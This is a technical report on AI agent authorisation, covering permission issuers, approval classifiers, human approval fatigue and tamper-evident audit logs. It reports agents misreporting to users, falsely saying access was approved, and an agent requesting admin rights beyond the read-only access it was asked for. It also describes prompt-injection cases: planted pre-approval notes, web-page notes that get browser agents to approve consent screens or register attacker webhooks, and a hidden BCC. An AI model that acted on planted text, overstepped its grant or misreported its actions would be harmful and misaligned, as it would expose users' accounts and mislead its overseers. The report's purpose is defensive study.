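Suppose the coding assistant is summarising issues in "webshop" when it requests write access and adds that the maintainer approved this in the morning. A policy engine ignores this claim and checks for a recorded approval. A model acting as the issuer may count the claim as a reason to grant access, because models are used as issuers for their ability to weigh reasons.

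*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that a check that reads only the call can't always be right. Suppose an airline requires customers to confirm a booking before an agent makes it. The call is identical whether or not the customer confirmed, so the check must give the same answer in both cases and will get one of them wrong. The same reasoning applies to a model that relies on the agent's claim of approval. A true claim and a false one can have the same text, so the model can't tell them apart without other evidence.

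Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an earlier system whose fixed code has no access to the conversation, with simulated airline customers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, ToolGuard blocked 78.5% of attempted changes, and the number of legitimate tasks that the agent completed in all four trials fell from 13 to 5 out of 26. The researchers' own system, PolicyGuard, uses a separate model to read the whole conversation and the airline's policy before each change. It blocked 37.1% of attempts, and the agent completed 15 of the 26 tasks.

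A model can also be too rigid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the checker, once rejected a customer's clear confirmation because the reply wasn't literally "yes".

### Claims that someone has already approved

Kang and colleagues also tested whether false claims could get past PolicyGuard. They used 24 tasks in which a simulated customer wants something the policy forbids and the agent should refuse. In the first probe, the customer insists that a supervisor has already authorised the request. In the second, the customer claims to have completed the identity check and other required steps earlier in the session. In the third, the researchers planted notes of pre-approval in the output of two of the agent's tools. GPT-5.4 was both agent and checker. The table shows how many tasks ended correctly in all four trials.

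| False claim | Agent alone | Agent with PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| A supervisor has already approved | 18 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| The customer has already completed the checks | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| A planted note says the request is pre-approved | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

The claim of prior authorisation hurt PolicyGuard most, cutting its lead over the unprotected agent from six tasks to three. But with so few tasks and only one wording of each claim, differences of two or three tasks could be chance.

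PolicyGuard's main defence is an instruction to trust only what tools have confirmed, whatever the user says. This doesn't cover the planted notes, because they arrive as tool output. Even so, forbidden changes got through in only 2 of 96 trials with those notes, compared with 11 of 96 without PolicyGuard, and the notes didn't directly cause either one. Kang and colleagues caution that this resistance may be specific to the notes they used.

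In these probes the false claims came from the customer or the tools. In the ordinary trials, the checker made two mistakes by approving calls based on the agent's own false claims, without any tool result to support them. One claim was that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the other was that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The airline's simulated booking system rejected both calls, so nothing changed.

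A model can produce the false evidence itself. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a user claims to be the model's developer, and the model correctly answers that it can't verify this. The user then asks it to devise a test. The model writes the questions, marks the answers and declares the user verified. According to the Qwen and Mistral models' output, this status brought no extra access, so the study shows false authentication but not a wider grant. A wider grant could follow if software treated the model's verdict as proof of identity when deciding which tools to allow.

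An agent may act on a real approval that doesn't apply to its action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do, and in the other five, the facts behind the approval had since changed. The paper proposes that the service check, at the moment it makes a change, that a current approval covers that exact change.

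### A browser agent that presses "Approve"

Many services leave the issuer's decision to the user, who presses a button on a consent screen. An agent working in the user's signed-in browser can press that button too. Hossen's *The Agent Clicks Approve* measured how often text planted on a web page makes an agent press it. The agent is then a confused deputy, because it acts with the authority of the user's session while the planted text determines what it approves.

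The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and all the pages came from a local server. In the first scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page described an access request as blocking the work and linked to the consent screen. In the second, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks. The note there gave a webhook address, an outside URL where the service would send the account's billing events. Neither note told the agent to ignore its task.

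| Task and page | Defence | Agent sent the request | Service carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task doesn't name the access, and the page has a planted note | None | 73 of 73 | 73 of 73 |
| Same | Rule in the prompt (Haiku, consent only) | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Same | Check at the service | 70 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Same task, harmless note | None in 19 runs, check at the service in 73 | 0 of 92 | 0 of 92 |
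| The task names the access | Check at the service | 73 of 73 | 73 of 73 |
| The task names one account and the page another | Check at the service | 5 of 5 (Haiku), 0 of 8 (GPT-5.5) | 0 of 13 |

The 73 undefended attacks consisted of 53 consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations. The consent screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", and one version asked the reader to review the details before approving, but these warning signs made no difference.

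Under the rule in Haiku's prompt, only the user's task could authorise access, and page text was untrusted. Seven of the ten attacks still succeeded, and one of ten legitimate approvals failed to complete. On another version of the pages, only one in ten attacks succeeded under the same rule. Those pages labelled the planted note as untrusted in their code and used standard consent wording, which may have helped the model recognise the situation the rule described. Testing only on those pages would have made the rule look much stronger than it was.

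The service checked each request against a list of what the task authorised, which Hossen set before the agent opened any page. The list named the app and account for a consent request and the address for a webhook, and the service rejected anything else. The agents fell for the planted notes as often as before, and many tried again after a refusal, sending 103 requests over the 70 runs. Retrying didn't help because the service made the same comparison each time.

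The case with two accounts shows that the list has to name the account as well as the app. A list that named only the app would have let Haiku's five approvals through. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and never asked for approval.

The attack could still reach the user through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. In two others, the answer falsely stated that the access had been approved. A user who followed the agent's advice would complete the attack by hand, so the service should show the user directly what it refused.

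An undefended agent won't always fall for such a note. On the labelled pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and Haiku's approvals fell from 10 of 10 runs to 4 of 10 when the note was less direct and in small print. The check's perfect record depends on a correct list. If a user says "complete the pending setup" and the page gives a legitimate address, the service will refuse that address until the user restates the task with it. An outside service would also need a way to detect that an agent is controlling the session, and would have to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter.

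### Keeping the agent's argument from the issuer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier model makes these decisions. The classifier decides on single actions and doesn't issue credentials, but an agent could try to persuade it in the same ways. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing the current project need no approval, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

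The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, so the agent can't argue that the user implicitly agreed earlier or that a file it wants to delete is its own. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

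Without the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier can lack evidence it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic tested two alternatives. A classifier that also received the agent's messages and tool results did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

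The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking, and the second reasons through whatever the first flags.

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn a block, so it was bound to increase misses as well as remove false alarms. With just 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

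In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Because the user's own words are ambiguous, the classifier can make this mistake even when the agent's argument is removed.

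It also makes imitating the user's messages a way to get calls approved. In *Ajar*, Sharma and colleagues report that auto mode allowed every call they tested when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. When one agent delegates to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the second agent's work looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier judge that instruction before the second agent starts.

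Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the classifier also had a category of actions it is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This makes the classifier more like a fixed rule where a mistake would be hardest to undo.

In one internal case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the call. The classifier could detect the mismatch by comparing the request with the call, without Claude's reasons for choosing that role.

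### Human approval fatigue

The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Claude Code and was part of Anthropic's reason for building auto mode. By August the rate was 97%.

Anthropic also ran the controlled study in which only 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command. It gave them coding work without saying which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed the dangerous command instead of the real one. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent that has made dozens of harmless requests therefore has a better chance of getting a harmful one approved.

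The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command would have done them no harm, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. People may be more careful with their own code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently push back when a decision seems worth their attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

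An agent can also wear an approver down on purpose. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that none of the seven software frameworks for building agents that they could test for this limited the number of approval requests in a run. In five, an agent could raise 20 at once. They also simulated an approver who reads each request but sometimes misses a detail. Without limits, flooding this approver with requests always succeeded. When the system allowed one pending request at a time and locked the agent out after three refusals, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. These rates depend on assumed error rates, since no people took part.

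Auto mode stops an agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, then asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Elastic least privilege adds a penalty to each repeated request. Both limit how often an agent can try, but a person may still make the final decision, and what that person reads can affect it.

### Explanations from the issuer's own facts

Parkinson and colleagues propose that the issuer write the explanation an owner sees, using facts it already holds. These would include the task, the permissions requested, and whether the session has involved private data or untrusted text. An attacker who controls the agent could then make it request access but couldn't choose how the request is described. Parkinson and colleagues leave the idea for future user studies.

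Kodathala and colleagues tested something similar for single actions, with language models as the approvers. In one example, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the email. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, but all refused when they instead read a card listing both recipients, which trusted software had generated from the call itself.

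Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with only the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text in place of a message body. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

The card also carried the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model, but it mattered more for a simulated approver that believes whatever the agent writes. When the agent lied about its action, attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time, whether it saw the card with the box or only the agent's description. When it saw the card without the box, the rate fell to 5%. Until someone tests this on people, leaving out the agent's explanation seems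 safer.

A truthful description of a call may not reveal what the call will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it deletes, and that could include the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed environment and then shows the approver what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

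The test used 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper took over the approvals in Claude Code. Auto mode's classifier ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in this test, so the result may not match the product Anthropic ships.

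In a separate comparison outside Claude Code, the same approver model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it saw only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it also saw the effects. Seeing the effects also reduced harm from 17.6% to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious tool might detect the sealed environment and behave well until later. The method also works only for effects the system can undo, so it can't preview a real payment or an email that has to leave the machine.

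## What does the audit trail record, and what can it prove?

An audit trail can show which permissions an issuer granted, to which agent and for which user, and whether anyone changed those entries later. It can show that no entries are missing only if someone other than the agent kept a second record. It can't show that the agent should have received the permissions, because an issuer writes the same kind of entry even when someone has deceived it.

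### What belongs in the record

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the coding assistant could read the issues in "webshop" last March. They have to trace the token it used back to a grant, and the grant back to a task and the reasons for approving it. A log line showing that GitHub accepted the token doesn't help much.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is drafting a minimum set of audit fields as part of AIMS, a framework for agents' identities and permissions. AIMS grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that an IETF working group has adopted. The draft's July version, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), lists seven items that audit events must record. The table compares them with a fuller record.

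| What a useful record holds | Example for the webshop task | AIMS minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's request and a task number | Only an identifier that links related events |
| User | The developer who made the request | Yes, if the agent acts for someone |
| Agent | The coding assistant | Yes |
| Permissions requested | Read issues in "webshop" | Yes, as a resource and an action |
| Permissions granted | Read issues in "webshop" | The decision, but no list of permissions |
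| Policy version | Version 12 of the company's rules | No |
| Grounds | The rule that matched, or the model's scores | Only a risk assessment that influenced the decision |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | No |
| Each use | Listed the open issues in "webshop" at 10:02 | The action, resource and time, but not the arguments |
| Revocation | Revoked at 10:04 because the task had ended | Yes, with the cause |

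The most serious gap is the missing arguments. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum includes the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient, and suggests adding them. Without them, an email to the user's boss and one to an attacker could produce the same entry, apart from the time and the identifier.

AIMS tells organisations to keep versions of their policies, but it doesn't require each event to record which version applied. If a company loosens a rule in April, an auditor can't tell from a March entry alone which rule the issuer followed.

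The grounds for issuing a credential depend on the kind of issuer. A policy engine can record the rule that matched, any risk score and the approval status, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. An issuer that uses a model like Noyan's classifier could record the score for each permission, the thresholds and the model's version. An explanation written by the agent is weaker evidence because, as Silverlock warns, an attacker who can influence an agent's actions through the text it reads can influence its reports in the same way.

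The log should identify each credential without containing it, since anyone who found a working token in the log could use it. The AIMS text recommends logging an identifier or a hash (a short fingerprint) of the token.

### Telling the agent from the user

When an agent calls a service for a user, the service often logs the call as if the user had made it. South (2025) describes this problem in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation. If a file disappears, an investigator can't tell from such a log whether the user or the agent deleted it.

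The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the service can't tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, the token identifies the user in its "subject" field and the agent in a separate "act" (actor) claim. For the webshop task, the subject would be the developer and the actor the coding assistant, and the service could log both names with every call.

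The authorisation server decides whether to include the claim, so an agent may still get a token that names only the user. AIMS separates the user and the agent slightly differently, putting the user in the subject field and the agent in a field called "client_id".

Nested actor claims can also show how a task passed between agents. If the assistant hands some work to a helper, the outer claim names the helper and the claim inside it names the assistant. The service must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields. So a missing or false earlier actor can't change what the service allows, but it could lead an investigator to the wrong agent.

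Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or check this history across several exchanges. They propose six ways to do so.

Even a correct history doesn't show whose idea an action was. If the assistant follows an instruction in an issue that an attacker planted, the token still names only the developer and the assistant.

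### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The same data always produces the same hash, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each row of a log contains the hash of the row before it, so changing one row affects every later hash.

Kodathala (2026) uses such a chain in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against a policy the agents can't read or change. The gateway adds a row for every identity check and every decision about a tool call. It calculates each row's hash with a standard function called SHA-256:

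hash of row n = SHA-256(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)

Suppose a log has three rows. In row 1, the issuer grants permission to read issues in "webshop". In row 2, it grants permission to read code in "payroll". In row 3, it revokes both. Someone with access to the database wants to hide the second grant by changing "payroll" to "webshop". The table shows each step of the attempt, using invented four-character hashes instead of real 64-character ones.

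| | Original log | Row 2 edited | Row 2's hash replaced too | Row 3 rewritten as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository named in row 2 | payroll | webshop | webshop | webshop |
| Row 2's hash, stored in row 2 | 9c27 | 9c27 | 41d0 | 41d0 |
| Row 2's hash, stored in row 3 | 9c27 | 9c27 | 9c27 | 41d0 |
| Row 3's own hash | e58b | e58b | e58b | b713 |
| Result of checking the chain | Valid | Row 2's contents no longer produce 9c27 | Rows 2 and 3 disagree about row 2's hash | Valid |
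| Comparison with an outside copy of the last hash (e58b) | Match | Match | Match | No match |

The check detects an edit to a row, even if the editor also replaces that row's hash. But the chain uses no secret, so someone who can rewrite every row from the edit onwards can recalculate the hashes and produce a valid chain. Detecting this requires a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. Kodathala's gateway can report that hash so that the operator can store it where the log's administrators can't change it, such as in a public append-only log.

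The outside copy protects only the rows that existed when the operator made it. If the operator saves the latest hash once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries undetected. The intruder can also delete those entries from the end of the log, as Muruaga acknowledges, because rows 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without row 3. A mismatch doesn't reveal what the log used to contain, so the operator also needs a backup.

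### Writing the record before the action

If a system logs an action only after it has run, a crash before the log entry is written leaves no record of the action. An attacker could also disable the log and then act unrecorded. Muruaga's gateway avoids this by recording the action, the agent, the scope, the policy version, the parameters and the decision before it lets the action run. If it can't reach the log store, it refuses the action. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent tried to act while the store was down, and the gateway blocked the action.

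The disadvantage is that a fault in the logging system stops every agent. Writing the log entry first also takes time. Muruaga reports that 99% of authorisation checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds, but this excludes the time to write to an outside store.

A record written before an action shows that the gateway allowed it, but not that it succeeded. If the mail server rejects a message, the log could make it look as though the agent sent it, unless the gateway adds a second entry with the outcome. A proposed companion to AIMS, also an IETF draft, pairs a signed record of the exact request the issuer authorised with a later record of the request the software sent. An auditor could compare the two to see whether, for example, the recipient had changed.

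The resulting trail records every action that goes through the gateway. Muruaga describes it as complete, saying that no action runs without a record, but a call made directly to the service with a leftover token does not appear in it.

### Are the logs "complete and tamper-proof"?

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses. Zhao notes that the law doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Companies commonly claim that their logs are complete and tamper-proof, which Zhao treats as two separate claims. Signatures and a hash chain, checked against a copy held by another party, can reveal changes to the entries but can't prevent them. An auditor needs a second record, which the agent doesn't write, to test whether the log is complete.

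Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, the agent also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so no test of the log alone can confirm that every email had approval. Signing the log or storing its latest hash elsewhere doesn't help, because the third email was never in it.

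A worked example from Zhao, which uses invented records, shows what a second record adds. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao turns this into a claim that an auditor can check: every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March fell within a grant that named the recipient and the attachment, and a person had approved that grant before the agent sent the email. The agent, the issuer and the mail gateway each keep a log.

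| Email | Agent's log | Issuer's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names a grant | Has a matching grant | Delivered as approved | Followed the policy |
| Second | Has only a confirmation from the chat window | Has no grant | Delivered | Broke the policy |
| Third | Names no grant | Lost in a storage migration | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth | Has no entry | Has no grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

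The second email disproves the firm's claim if the issuer's log is complete for that period. The user may have clicked "yes" in the chat window, but the agent's own interface recorded that click. Under AIMS, such a confirmation isn't enough unless it is tied to a grant from the authorisation server.

In the fourth case, the agent's log passes every signature and hash check, yet an email is missing from it. The agent may have sent the email by a route it didn't log, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the mail gateway recorded which software sent each message, that record could help distinguish these possibilities.

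One violation disproves the claim, but confirming it requires matching every delivery to a grant and having a gateway that no email can bypass. Zhao's proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. In the example, the firm's departments keep all three logs, so an auditor who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from outside it.

Few agent systems have even an internal second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the agent's harness wrote the log. The researchers also ran 14 tasks on five harnesses and asked AI models and people to examine the logs. These readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to the logs. Zhao also reports from this work that a hash chain over the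 harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all 28.

Task-scoped credentials make it easier to get a record besides the agent's own, because the issuer and the service are already separate from the agent. The issuer can log what it granted, and the service can log what the agent used. Permissions used without a matching grant may indicate a leftover token, while those granted but never used may have been unnecessary for the task. Comparing the logs requires an identifier that appears in both. A draft audit architecture submitted to the IETF would have every participant write its own records and pass on the details that link them. An independent third party could also keep a log.

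### When a deceived issuer leaves a normal record

Suppose an instruction from a planted issue ends up in the summary of a long session. The issuer reads in the summary that the user wants the bug compared with code in "payroll", and it grants access for that false reason. Its log correctly records the user, the agent, the current policy and the expiry time. The hash chain is intact, and GitHub's log matches the issuer's. All the checks described so far pass, because they test only whether the record matches what happened.

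To discover this later, an investigator needs the exact text that the issuer read and, stored separately, the user's original message. Comparing them would show that the user never mentioned "payroll". The company should also keep:

- the source of each passage, such as the user, an email, a tool or another agent
- any tool descriptions that the issuer relied on
- any claim that someone had already approved the access, and the evidence for it
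- the description that a human approver saw.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends logging agents' reasoning, including the plans they rejected and how retrieved information influenced their decisions. These logs could help trace the request back to the planted issue, but the reasoning needs to be checked against other records because the misled agent wrote it.

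If the issuer is a model, an investigator could run it again without the suspicious passage to see whether it would still grant the access. A hosted model may have changed since the decision, so the company should also keep the original output. It should keep the full text the issuer read rather than only a hash, because a hash can confirm that a surviving copy matches the original but can't recover a lost text.

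Some deceptions leave no mismatch between the user's message and the issuer's input, such as when an impostor types a false description into someone else's account. The investigator then has to look outside the log, perhaps by asking the account's owner whether they made the request. Zhao also points out that no record can show what an approver understood when giving approval.

Storing the issuer's input creates a privacy risk, because task descriptions and summaries can include private emails, customer records and even passwords. A log of them all may reveal more than any single credential would. Silverlock argues that useful logging doesn't require capturing every prompt, response and piece of reasoning. This is right for most questions about what an agent did, but in a case of deception the issuer's input is the main evidence.

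A reasonable compromise would be to keep only what the issuer read, encrypt it, store it apart from the main log and restrict access to a few people. Surapani and colleagues similarly suggest encrypting selected fields and limiting who can read them, for what purpose and for how long. They add that logs shared between organisations still need clearer rules.

Kodathala's gateway can delete old text without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers a fingerprint of the text instead of the text. The gateway can erase the text, keep the row and record the deletion as a new row. A company can then honour a request to delete personal data and still prove what the gateway decided. But once the text is gone, nobody can compare it with the user's request. If the company keeps text for 90 days, a deception discovered after six months may be impossible to prove.

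### Using logs to adjust future grants

Logs can also show where grants are too broad or too narrow. In Silverlock's design for Cloudflare, a template sets the permissions for each type of task, and a "Grant Review Loop" checks for both problems. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it. If tasks keep failing after the same refusal, it may propose adding the missing permission. A person reviews each proposal, and approved changes apply only to future tasks, so an attacker can't use the loop to widen access in the current one.

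Neither signal is conclusive. An unused permission may be there for a rare emergency. If one run in 200 needs it, the chance that 50 runs in a row never use it is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. An agent may also regularly use a permission it doesn't need, for example by opening an irrelevant file on every run.

Repeated refusals are weaker evidence still, because an attacker can make the agent repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Silverlock therefore calls for both the task's definition and the resource's owner to support any addition. Undetected deceptions could also distort the review. If a false description once got the assistant into "payroll" and nobody noticed, the log contains a successful use that looks like a genuine need.

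Small additions to a task template's permissions can rebuild standing access. Suppose the template for summarising issues starts with two permissions, and a reviewer approves one more each month because a run failed without it. After a year the template has 14, although most runs still need only two. Each credential expires within minutes, but the issuer grants all 14 again for the next task, so the agent has them whenever it works. The baseline in Parkinson and colleagues' scheme can grow in the same way.

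Access can drift from what an organisation intended even without an attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes how this happens as people change teams, records go out of date and administrators update agents without reviewing their permissions.

A reviewer who sees only the latest addition will probably miss how much the template's permissions have grown overall. It would be safer to show the whole template beside its original version and check all its permissions together for forbidden combinations. If the extra permissions came from runs where users wanted a bug investigated, the reviewer could create a separate template for that job and leave the summary task with its original two permissions.
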